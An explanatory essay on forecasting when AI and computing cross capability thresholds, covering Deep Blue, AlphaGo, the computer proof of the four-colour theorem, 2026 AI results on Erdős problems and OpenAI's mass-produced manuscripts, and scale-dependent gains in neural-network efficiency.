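The machine that beat Kasparov examined 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's paper *Deep Blue*. The forecast, in print two years before the win, was therefore very good. It could easily have failed, because Belle's gains had tapered off beyond eight plies. Hsu and colleagues noted that faster machines had not shown the same tapering, though they could not say why.

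The date depended on how much effort IBM put in. If computing power had only doubled every 18 months, a 216-fold increase would have taken until 2001. IBM reached it four years earlier by designing its own chess chips and running 480 of them in parallel. Forecasts that didn't use a measured relationship between speed and playing strength were much less accurate. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer champion within ten years. Kasparov said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat one in a tournament that same year.

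Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their 1996 match, although Thompson and colleagues date the machine's victory to that year. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu (1999) wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice." IBM upgraded the machine, and Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the win partly to speed, and partly to a complex scoring function and to searching some lines much deeper than others.

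### The same strength from a desktop computer

Deep Blue needed so much hardware partly because its software was poor by later standards. In *measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, could examine until its rating fell to Kasparov's. He concluded that it would have matched the champion on a 486, a desktop processor from 1994. The next year, he repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* using measured speeds for old processors, and the date moved to 1997. He considers the second result closer to reality, although the speeds he matched to each year could still be off by a factor of a few.

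Whichever date is used, an ordinary home computer with better software could have matched IBM's supercomputer in 1997. Actual desktop programs did not reach that level until about 2006. Hippke estimates that better software reduces the compute needed by two to three orders of magnitude. But developing that software took a great deal of compute. Stockfish's developers test their changes by running thousands of fast games, which would have been very slow in 1994.

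Hippke's results also show that any one program gains less and less from extra speed. A tenfold increase in the number of positions per move gained Stockfish 8 more than 600 points when it was restricted to a few thousand positions, but only about 70 near its top speed. The steady gain of 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found therefore describes a succession of programs, each written for the faster computers of its day.

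### Go: a hundred years, or nineteen

After Deep Blue's victory, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months' practice. In a 2016 article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, the reporter called this the prevailing wisdom. Hut was right that the programs were weak, but their weakness didn't show how fast they would improve.

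Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team made a better forecast. In 2007 he guessed that a machine able to search a trillion positions per second would play Go at the highest level, as prostoalex reported in *Cracking Go*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. That is 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a 5,000-fold increase from 1997 would take about 18 years, until 2015. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power in 2016.

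The agreement is partly luck. The figure of 7,500 comes from counting AlphaGo's chips, assuming each contained 16 processors like Deep Blue's, and multiplying by 100 for two decades of improvement. Thompson and colleagues warn that it may be far too low, since some of AlphaGo's chips had about 65,000 multiplying units each. Hsu also had a different kind of machine in mind from AlphaGo, which examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue and spent much more computation on each.

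Programmers had never found a good function for scoring Go positions. In 2006 they got around the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it and concentrating on the moves that turn out well. Programs soon matched advanced amateurs on a 9×9 board, which is much smaller than the full 19×19 board. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on human games and on games that AlphaGo played against itself.

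### Was AlphaGo a jump on its own trend?

Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware accounting for around half of the gain, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*. A stone is an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board at the start as a handicap. When AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015, the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), experts had expected such a program to be at least ten years away.

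Just before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that much of AlphaGo's jump in strength came from greater resources. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on its program. With one graphics processor and 48 ordinary ones, AlphaGo's rating was around 2,200, only slightly above the best earlier programs, but on the largest cluster it was well over 3,000.

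Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. AlphaGo gained 800 points from hardware alone, which equals nearly ten years of average progress if the two rating scales are comparable. At the usual rate of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the extra hardware should have added 400 to 600 points, depending on which type of processor is counted. On these figures, AlphaGo's gain was much further above the yearly trend than above the trend for computing power.

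The date was also less of a surprise than Google suggests. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, but sped up again in the months before AlphaGo's first win. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had developed a nearly unbeatable poker program, told Brundage that overtaking humans at Go would take five years at most.

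The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sees AlphaGo as a break in the trend. In a passage from the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have much less than 95% of the ability. He says AlphaGo's technology had many gradual precursors, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength. His view is compatible with Brundage's account, because a method that makes good use of a large cluster can produce a jump as soon as someone pays for the cluster. Nobody outside DeepMind could see how smoothly the program had improved before its first public result.

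### A smooth measure and a sharp event

There is no such dispute about the trend in chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating on a Swedish association's list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress at the earlier rate and came at about the time the association began testing on faster computers. The trend showed nothing unusual in 1997.

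The 1997 match was a sudden event because a match has a winner. The table shows how a program's chance of winning a five-game match without draws changes as its rating passes the champion's.

| Program's rating minus champion's | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9% | 1% |
| −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +200 | 76% | 91% |
| +400 | 91% | 99% |

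Going from −200 to +200 turns a likely loss into a likely win. That gain takes just over ten years in chess and just under five in Go at Thompson and colleagues' average rates, and corresponds to about 45 times more compute. But champions rarely play matches against computers. Kasparov played the IBM team's machines in 1989, 1996 and 1997, so the public saw the machines lose twice and then win. The two sides were so close in strength in the last two matches that either side could have won each of them.

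The threshold in chess comes from the goal people chose, whereas the threshold in factoring is part of the calculation itself. A chess program just below the threshold is nearly as useful as one just above it. Researchers can create similar thresholds when they score AI language models only on completely correct answers. Chess ratings, which rose smoothly, were still useful for predicting the win over Kasparov. He was rated on the same scale as the programs, so Hsu and colleagues could work out how much their program had to improve. Most research goals have no such rating, so a forecaster can know the trend very well without knowing what level would be enough.

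## Mathematical proof: steps beyond what a researcher can carry out or check

Mathematicians accept a theorem only when they have a complete proof. For most of history, a person had to find that proof and other people had to check it. The thresholds in code-breaking and chess depended on computers, but in mathematics they can also depend on what a human mind can do.

### Four limits on a researcher

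One limit is speed. Richardson's forecast was beyond a single person mainly because the arithmetic took too long, and more people or more time would have solved that problem.

A person can hold only about four items in working memory at once, according to the psychologist Nelson Cowan. Most people cannot multiply 47 by 86 in their heads but can easily do it on paper, because the page holds the intermediate results. Adding people helps less than paper does, since someone still has to understand how the parts fit together.

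A person can also learn only so much in a career. There may be nobody qualified to work on a problem that requires deep knowledge of five fields, even if each has plenty of experts.

Finally, there may be ideas that no human can conceive. Noam Chomsky compares humans to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one whose solution depends on prime numbers.

| Limit | More people | More time | Better notation or theory |
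|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Help if the work divides up | Helps, unless there is a deadline | Can reduce the number of operations |
| Working memory | Help if the problem splits into parts | Helps little without written notes | Often helps most |
| Learning in a career | Help by specialising | Longer training leaves fewer years for research | Can shorten the training |
| Conceivable ideas | May help, because people differ | May help | May help, unless the limit applies to every human mind |

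Researchers rarely know which limit is stopping them. A problem that has been open for fifty years might need an idea that no human could come up with, or it might need the right specialist to have a month free to work on it.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, but later mathematicians continued to use Kempe's strategy.

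Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Every smaller map then needs at most four. A group of countries, or *configuration*, is reducible if it cannot occur in this smallest map, usually because one could shrink the configuration, colour the resulting smaller map with four colours, and turn that into a four-colouring of the original. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the four-colour theorem, because the smallest five-colour map would have to contain a configuration from the list, but none of them can occur in it.

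Kempe's own list consisted of countries with five neighbours or fewer. We can show that this list is unavoidable by giving each country with n neighbours a charge of 6 − n, counting the surrounding sea as a country. We can safely assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner, and Euler's formula then implies that the charges add up to 12. Since this total is positive, at least one country has a positive charge and therefore at most five neighbours. Kempe's colouring argument worked for up to four neighbours and failed for five.

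The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch set out to replace the five-neighbour case with a list of larger configurations. He moved charge between nearby countries according to fixed rules, a method now called discharging. The total charge stays at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and the rules limit what its surroundings can look like. Those possible surroundings make up the list. Around 1950 Heesch estimated that it would contain about 10,000 configurations.

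Each configuration then has to pass a test of reducibility. The countries around it form a ring, and the test goes through every way of colouring that ring. For a ring of n countries, the number of colourings, ignoring those that differ only by swapping colours, is

(3ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 + 3(−1)ⁿ) / 8

This gives 31 colourings for a ring of six countries, 199,291 for a ring of 14, and about 16 million for a ring of 18, the largest size Heesch considered. A person who dealt with one colouring a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 20 months for one ring of 14 and about 135 years for one ring of 18.

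Heesch had therefore specified the step and roughly estimated its size long before anyone could carry it out. In the 1960s he and Karl Dürre programmed the test, but Heesch could not get enough time on the large computers it needed.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof of the four colour theorem at the University of Illinois in 1976. They had spent years adjusting the discharging rules by trial and error until no configuration had a surrounding ring of more than 14 regions. Compared with a ring of 18, that cuts the number of colourings by a factor of 81. Their first list had 1,936 configurations, which they later cut to just under 1,500, and the computer work took about 1,200 hours. As with the ENIAC forecast, faster machines and a method that needed less computation together made the step feasible. Other groups were close behind, and Frank Allaire soon had an independent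 proof, which suggests that the date depended more on the state of computing than on a rare insight.

### A proof that nobody could read in full

Nobody could repeat the computer's work on the four-color theorem by hand, and some people doubted that the result was a proof at all. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, and that accepting this one meant relying on a kind of experiment. The usual reply is that people also make mistakes in long proofs, and Kempe's incorrect proof of the same theorem had stood for 11 years.

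The part of the proof that Appel and Haken did by hand caused more trouble than the part they did by computer. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of the discharging argument for his thesis and in 1981 reported an error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, gave up, and wrote their own along the same lines. Their proof has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and it still needs a computer.

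In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq, a *proof assistant*, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. He wrote both the mathematical argument and the case-checking in Coq. A sceptic now has to trust only a small checking program, the computer that runs it, and the short, readable statement of the theorem, rather than hundreds of pages of argument and a collection of special-purpose programs.

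The computer worked faster than people could, and the proof assistant kept track of the many cases. The proof needed no idea that people could not conceive, since its strategy was almost a century old.

### The burden of knowledge

A mathematician who wants to extend a theory has to learn it first. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and calls the effect the *burden of knowledge*. Researchers can respond by training longer or by specialising more narrowly. If they specialise, they need larger teams to cover the same ground.

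Jones's evidence fits this argument. In a 2010 paper, he found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors made their major contributions about six years later in life at the end of the 20th century than at the beginning. Part of the rise reflects an older population. But innovators also began producing major ideas about eight years later, and they did not make up for it by producing more in later life. In a 2009 paper on US patents, Jones found that inventors were getting older at their first patent, changing fields less often and working in larger teams.

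These trends could also arise because funders favour established researchers and cautious projects, which would make young scientists wait longer to pursue their own ideas, however much there is to learn. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis used a case from mathematics to separate the two explanations. The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of Soviet work. Afterwards, team sizes grew more in the branches where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest than in the others. Changes in funding or university careers would probably have affected both groups of branches, so the added knowledge is the more likely cause of the difference.

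A more basic objection is that new theories often replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Astronomers who wanted to improve Ptolemy's Earth-centred system had to master centuries of corrections to it. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses, later astronomers could forget most of those corrections. Jones himself, with Bruce Weinberg, found a similar effect in 20th-century physics. The age at which physicists did their Nobel-winning work fell while quantum mechanics was new and later rose again.

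Replacement lightens the burden from time to time. But Jones found an overall rise in age across a century that included quantum mechanics, so replacement did not happen often enough to stop the trend. A new theory also has to account for both old and new observations, which limits how much it can simplify.

Researchers can avoid some of the learning by relying on tools they do not understand. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, and a mathematician can cite a theorem without reading its proof. But citing the theorem does not help if the next advance depends on an idea in the proof.

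### Representing something correctly and grasping it intuitively

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that philosophers who believe parts of the world will always be beyond human understanding confuse several kinds of limit. People have *representational access* to something if they can develop an accurate scientific representation of it, and *imaginative understanding* if they grasp that representation immediately and intuitively. For example, nobody can picture a sphere in ten dimensions, but a student can calculate its volume. Similarly, mathematicians have a correct proof of the four-colour theorem but cannot take it in as a whole.

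Boudry, Vlerick and Edis also distinguish what a human brain can do alone from what it can do with external aids, such as writing, instruments and other people. They argue that people can keep combining such aids in new ways, with no fixed end. Anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should therefore show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

That standard is so demanding that probably nobody could meet it, even for a problem that really was hopeless. The argument also concerns what people could achieve eventually, so it does not help predict when a particular set of aids will be good enough. However, it is a good reason not to infer a permanent limit from a long record of failure, which lasted 124 years for the four-colour theorem.

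### Sixty-eight open problems

In 2026 AI systems began to find proofs as well as check them. Much of the early evidence concerned questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left a mixed collection of more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue, notes that many of the questions AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

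In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a fairer test that they developed for the research organisation Epoch AI. From 652 problems that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. He required that a solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. In a similar benchmark, access to such a collection made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because the models had already learned much of the literature in training.

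A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, resolved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. All the unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget, so each model's run cost about $20,000 at the intended limit, or roughly $10,000 per solution for Astra.

The team then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. These attempts do not count toward the benchmark score, but they show how much the results vary.

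| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Branching patterns inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
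| 571 | Connections possible without a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 altogether. Astra resolved none of the other 63 conjectures, although the team made 172 complete attempts at 56 of them.

A score of 2 out of 68 could easily be luck. A model with a 3% chance of resolving each conjecture would still score zero about 13% of the time. The repeated attempts are more informative. Astra resolved problems 74 and 126 every time, while the other four models failed at both. For those two problems, the difference between Astra and its predecessors looks like a real threshold. Astra still could not resolve most of the set at these budgets.

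The rules may underestimate mathematical ability, because finding an argument and writing it in Lean are different tasks. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model had settled another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

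By 29 October, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks solutions from any source. OpenAI had settled many of them at once that month by releasing a large collection of proofs. September's 3% was therefore a poor guide to the near future. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the 17 solutions came from several efforts with different models and budgets.

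### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They form 372 groups, each built around one main result. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model worked on about 4,000 problems, so it produced something worth publishing for about 9% of them. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these 372 problems (about 6% of those attempted) and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is similar to the $10,000 per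 solution in Epoch AI's test, although Epoch AI also required a proof in Lean.

Some results did not come from the standard three-hour procedure. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they include one of the most striking claims, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The zeros of this function govern how evenly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on a single line. The 199-page manuscript contains a claimed proof that none of them lie in a quarter of the strip where they could otherwise be.

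The day after publishing the collection, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave at the end of November. The Infobae article also quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

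A Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that this statement means what the paper claims. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed this for the collection as a whole. The zeta result is among the safer ones because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. A claimed proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions is less safe, because it fails if either of two other new results from the same release is wrong, and both were unconfirmed at the time.

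Even a valid Lean proof may not support the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying a proof that nobody has verified.

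Human checking is slow by comparison. In late October OpenAI claimed a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Even experts cannot follow some of the shorter manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. It is unclear whether such papers contain difficult ideas or are just badly written.

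### Beyond people, or only neglected?

Many of these problems had probably received little attention. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, suggesting that the model had posed them itself. A mathematician who spent a month on each of 4,000 problems would need more than 300 years. Three hundred mathematicians could finish in just over a year, but each would have to know the right field, so the burden of knowledge limits how easily they can divide the work. For such problems, AI mainly provides time and broad knowledge.

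Neglect cannot explain problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also has it, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. People had found sets in which it was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the percentage can be as small as you like.

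People had worked on this question for decades without finding the answer, but they can understand it now that they have it. Bloom has written a detailed sketch of the argument and reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural. So at least in this case, the difficulty was in finding the idea. Nobody can say whether another ten years of human work would have been enough to find it.

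Mathematicians may also have been working in the wrong direction. Astra's answers to problems 1 and 74 contradicted what Erdős had expected. If most mathematicians trusted his judgement, they would have spent more time looking for a proof than for a counterexample. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that some approaches may remain untried even on problems with a long history of attempts.

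Most of OpenAI's results therefore look like work that nobody had spent enough time on, and a few look like steps that the available researchers had tried and failed to take. There is no good evidence yet of a proof that people could never understand. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 groups of papers, they would use them to do new things, some of practical value. Understanding those ideas would take far longer than three hours per result.

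Heesch knew which calculation would settle the four-colour theorem and could estimate its size, which made it possible to predict when a proof would become feasible. Nobody could have predicted these solutions in that way. When an open problem has no known method, the compute needed is unknown until someone succeeds, and uncertain even then. Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 used essentially the same argument, but one cost more than three times as much as the other, and two further attempts found nothing.

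## Neural networks: methods that paid off only with enough compute

Researchers had the main methods for neural networks decades before they had computers powerful enough to show how well those methods worked, whereas for many open problems in mathematics, nobody has a method until somebody finds a proof. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes them little by little until the network gives good answers on a set of examples.

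In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 had error rates of about 28% and 26%. AlexNet's was about 15%, and the network helped start the deep-learning boom, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

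Little of the basic design was new. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a network with similar layers by 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits. The Toronto team added several refinements, but it also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards made for video games. Training took five to six days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if the cards ran at a third of their rated speed. One of the fastest supercomputers of the late 1980s, at under 3 billion operations a second, would have needed about six years for the same training, and nobody then had a million labelled photographs. The jump was also less abrupt than it appears from the contest results, since a Swiss group had won a traffic-sign recognition competition in 2011 with networks that ran on graphics cards.

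In a 2020 essay on what she called the *hardware lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, and graphics cards, though designed for games, do many of these multiplications at once. Hooker worries about ideas that today's machines handle badly, such as capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images that relies on operations current AI chips perform slowly.

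Her argument is hard to test because nobody has developed the ideas that lost for this reason. It is mostly about the type of machine, but the amount of compute can mislead researchers in much the same way, and that effect is easier to measure.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold improvement

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In *pretraining*, the main stage of its training, it guesses the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of text. Its average error is called its *loss*. In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho estimated that the algorithms of 2023 could reach a given loss with about 22,000 times less compute than those of 2012. The team inferred this from published results for hundreds of models and did not identify which inventions had produced the gain.

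In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind this progress. They started with a small modern network of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Efficiency gain over the older one |
|---|---|
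| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of the words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer response function for the network's units | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05× |

The modern network is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer can compare all the words in a passage with one another at once. The main earlier design, the LSTM, reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the one from switching designs, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two networks directly, they found only a 7.9-fold improvement.

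They explain the difference by comparing it to cars. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T did, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Anyone who judged the engine by that test would overestimate how much engines had improved. Tests that swap one component at a time can therefore exaggerate each one's importance.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested. These were 2× for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, 3× for better training text, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Together, the tested and untested improvements came to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

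### When the gain itself grows with compute

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is how many times less compute it needs to match an old one. Earlier work treated this gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). A test at one scale is enough to find f if it is constant. If f grows with C, the method is a *scale-dependent innovation*, and a test on a small model will underestimate its gain in a large one.

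To find out how f behaves, they trained networks of many sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted each design with a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + a × C^(−b)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A larger b means the rest of the loss falls faster as compute increases. Their estimates of b were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with components close to those of 2017, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. On these curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

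We can find the gain at any scale by setting two curves equal. With the published values of a (39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the early-style Transformer), an LSTM needs about 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.33 times the compute to match an early-style Transformer that uses C.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 60 |
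| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

The gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, the two Transformer curves are almost parallel, so the components invented since 2017 help by a similar factor at any scale.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide extra training compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it to enlarge the network. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the network about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly ten each in this case, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

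Kaplan's mistake wasted little compute at the scales he had measured. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, his rule wastes about 7% of the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP and less than a fifth at 10²⁰. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the corrected rule is 3.7 times as compute-efficient as his, and at 10²⁴ it would be about 18 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the 2023 level of compute, switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained under Kaplan's rule gave a gain of 352×, correcting the rule gave 3.7×, and everything else gave 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because the factors multiply, they compare logarithms, and find that the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The earlier estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times their total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions would have given a gain of only about 20×,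 less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law.

Efficiency can therefore appear to improve every year even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer keeps one design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and only trains larger and larger versions of it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training budgets kept rising as fast as they have been, the design's advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2×. Someone who measured progress against the LSTM would see steady improvement, all of it from a single change of design years earlier.

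### How much weight can the small experiments bear?

The study's headline result rests on a long extrapolation, from training runs that used at most around 10¹⁷ FLOP to models that used about 100,000 times more. Anson Ho, whose earlier estimate Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain, discussed a first version of their paper in an essay for Epoch AI. He found the case for scale dependence persuasive but called the extrapolation heroic, because the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

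Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the fitted exponents by widening and narrowing the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's by 25%. When they held the curve at its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they instead held the coefficient a fixed, which also moves the curve away from the measured points, the gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, which makes that finding much more reliable than the 3,360× figure.

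The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to choose settings for Transformers of each size, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. Similarly, researchers long believed that Transformers trained much worse with an older rule for adjusting parameters, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

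The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate, but this is also weak evidence because that estimate is very uncertain. Ho's essay gives a central value of a threefold improvement each year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. At 1.5× a year, eleven years of progress would come to less than 100×, and the small-scale gains would explain it without any scale dependence.

The Transformer's steeper slope is better supported, because Gundlach and colleagues observed it directly and a 2021 study of speech recognition found the same difference. But several other studies compared designs or training rules and found little change in the exponent. Scale dependence may therefore be rare, with two or three large examples that happen to dominate the record.

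Mixture of experts may be another example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant 2×, while two other studies put it at 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree on the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute. If the gain at the 2023 level were actually 7× and nothing else changed, the total would rise to about 11,800×, and scale-dependent changes would make up 97% of it.

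Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a partly independent test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly documented way of building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, those gains would be 44×, but changing both reduced compute by only about 15×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined their components.

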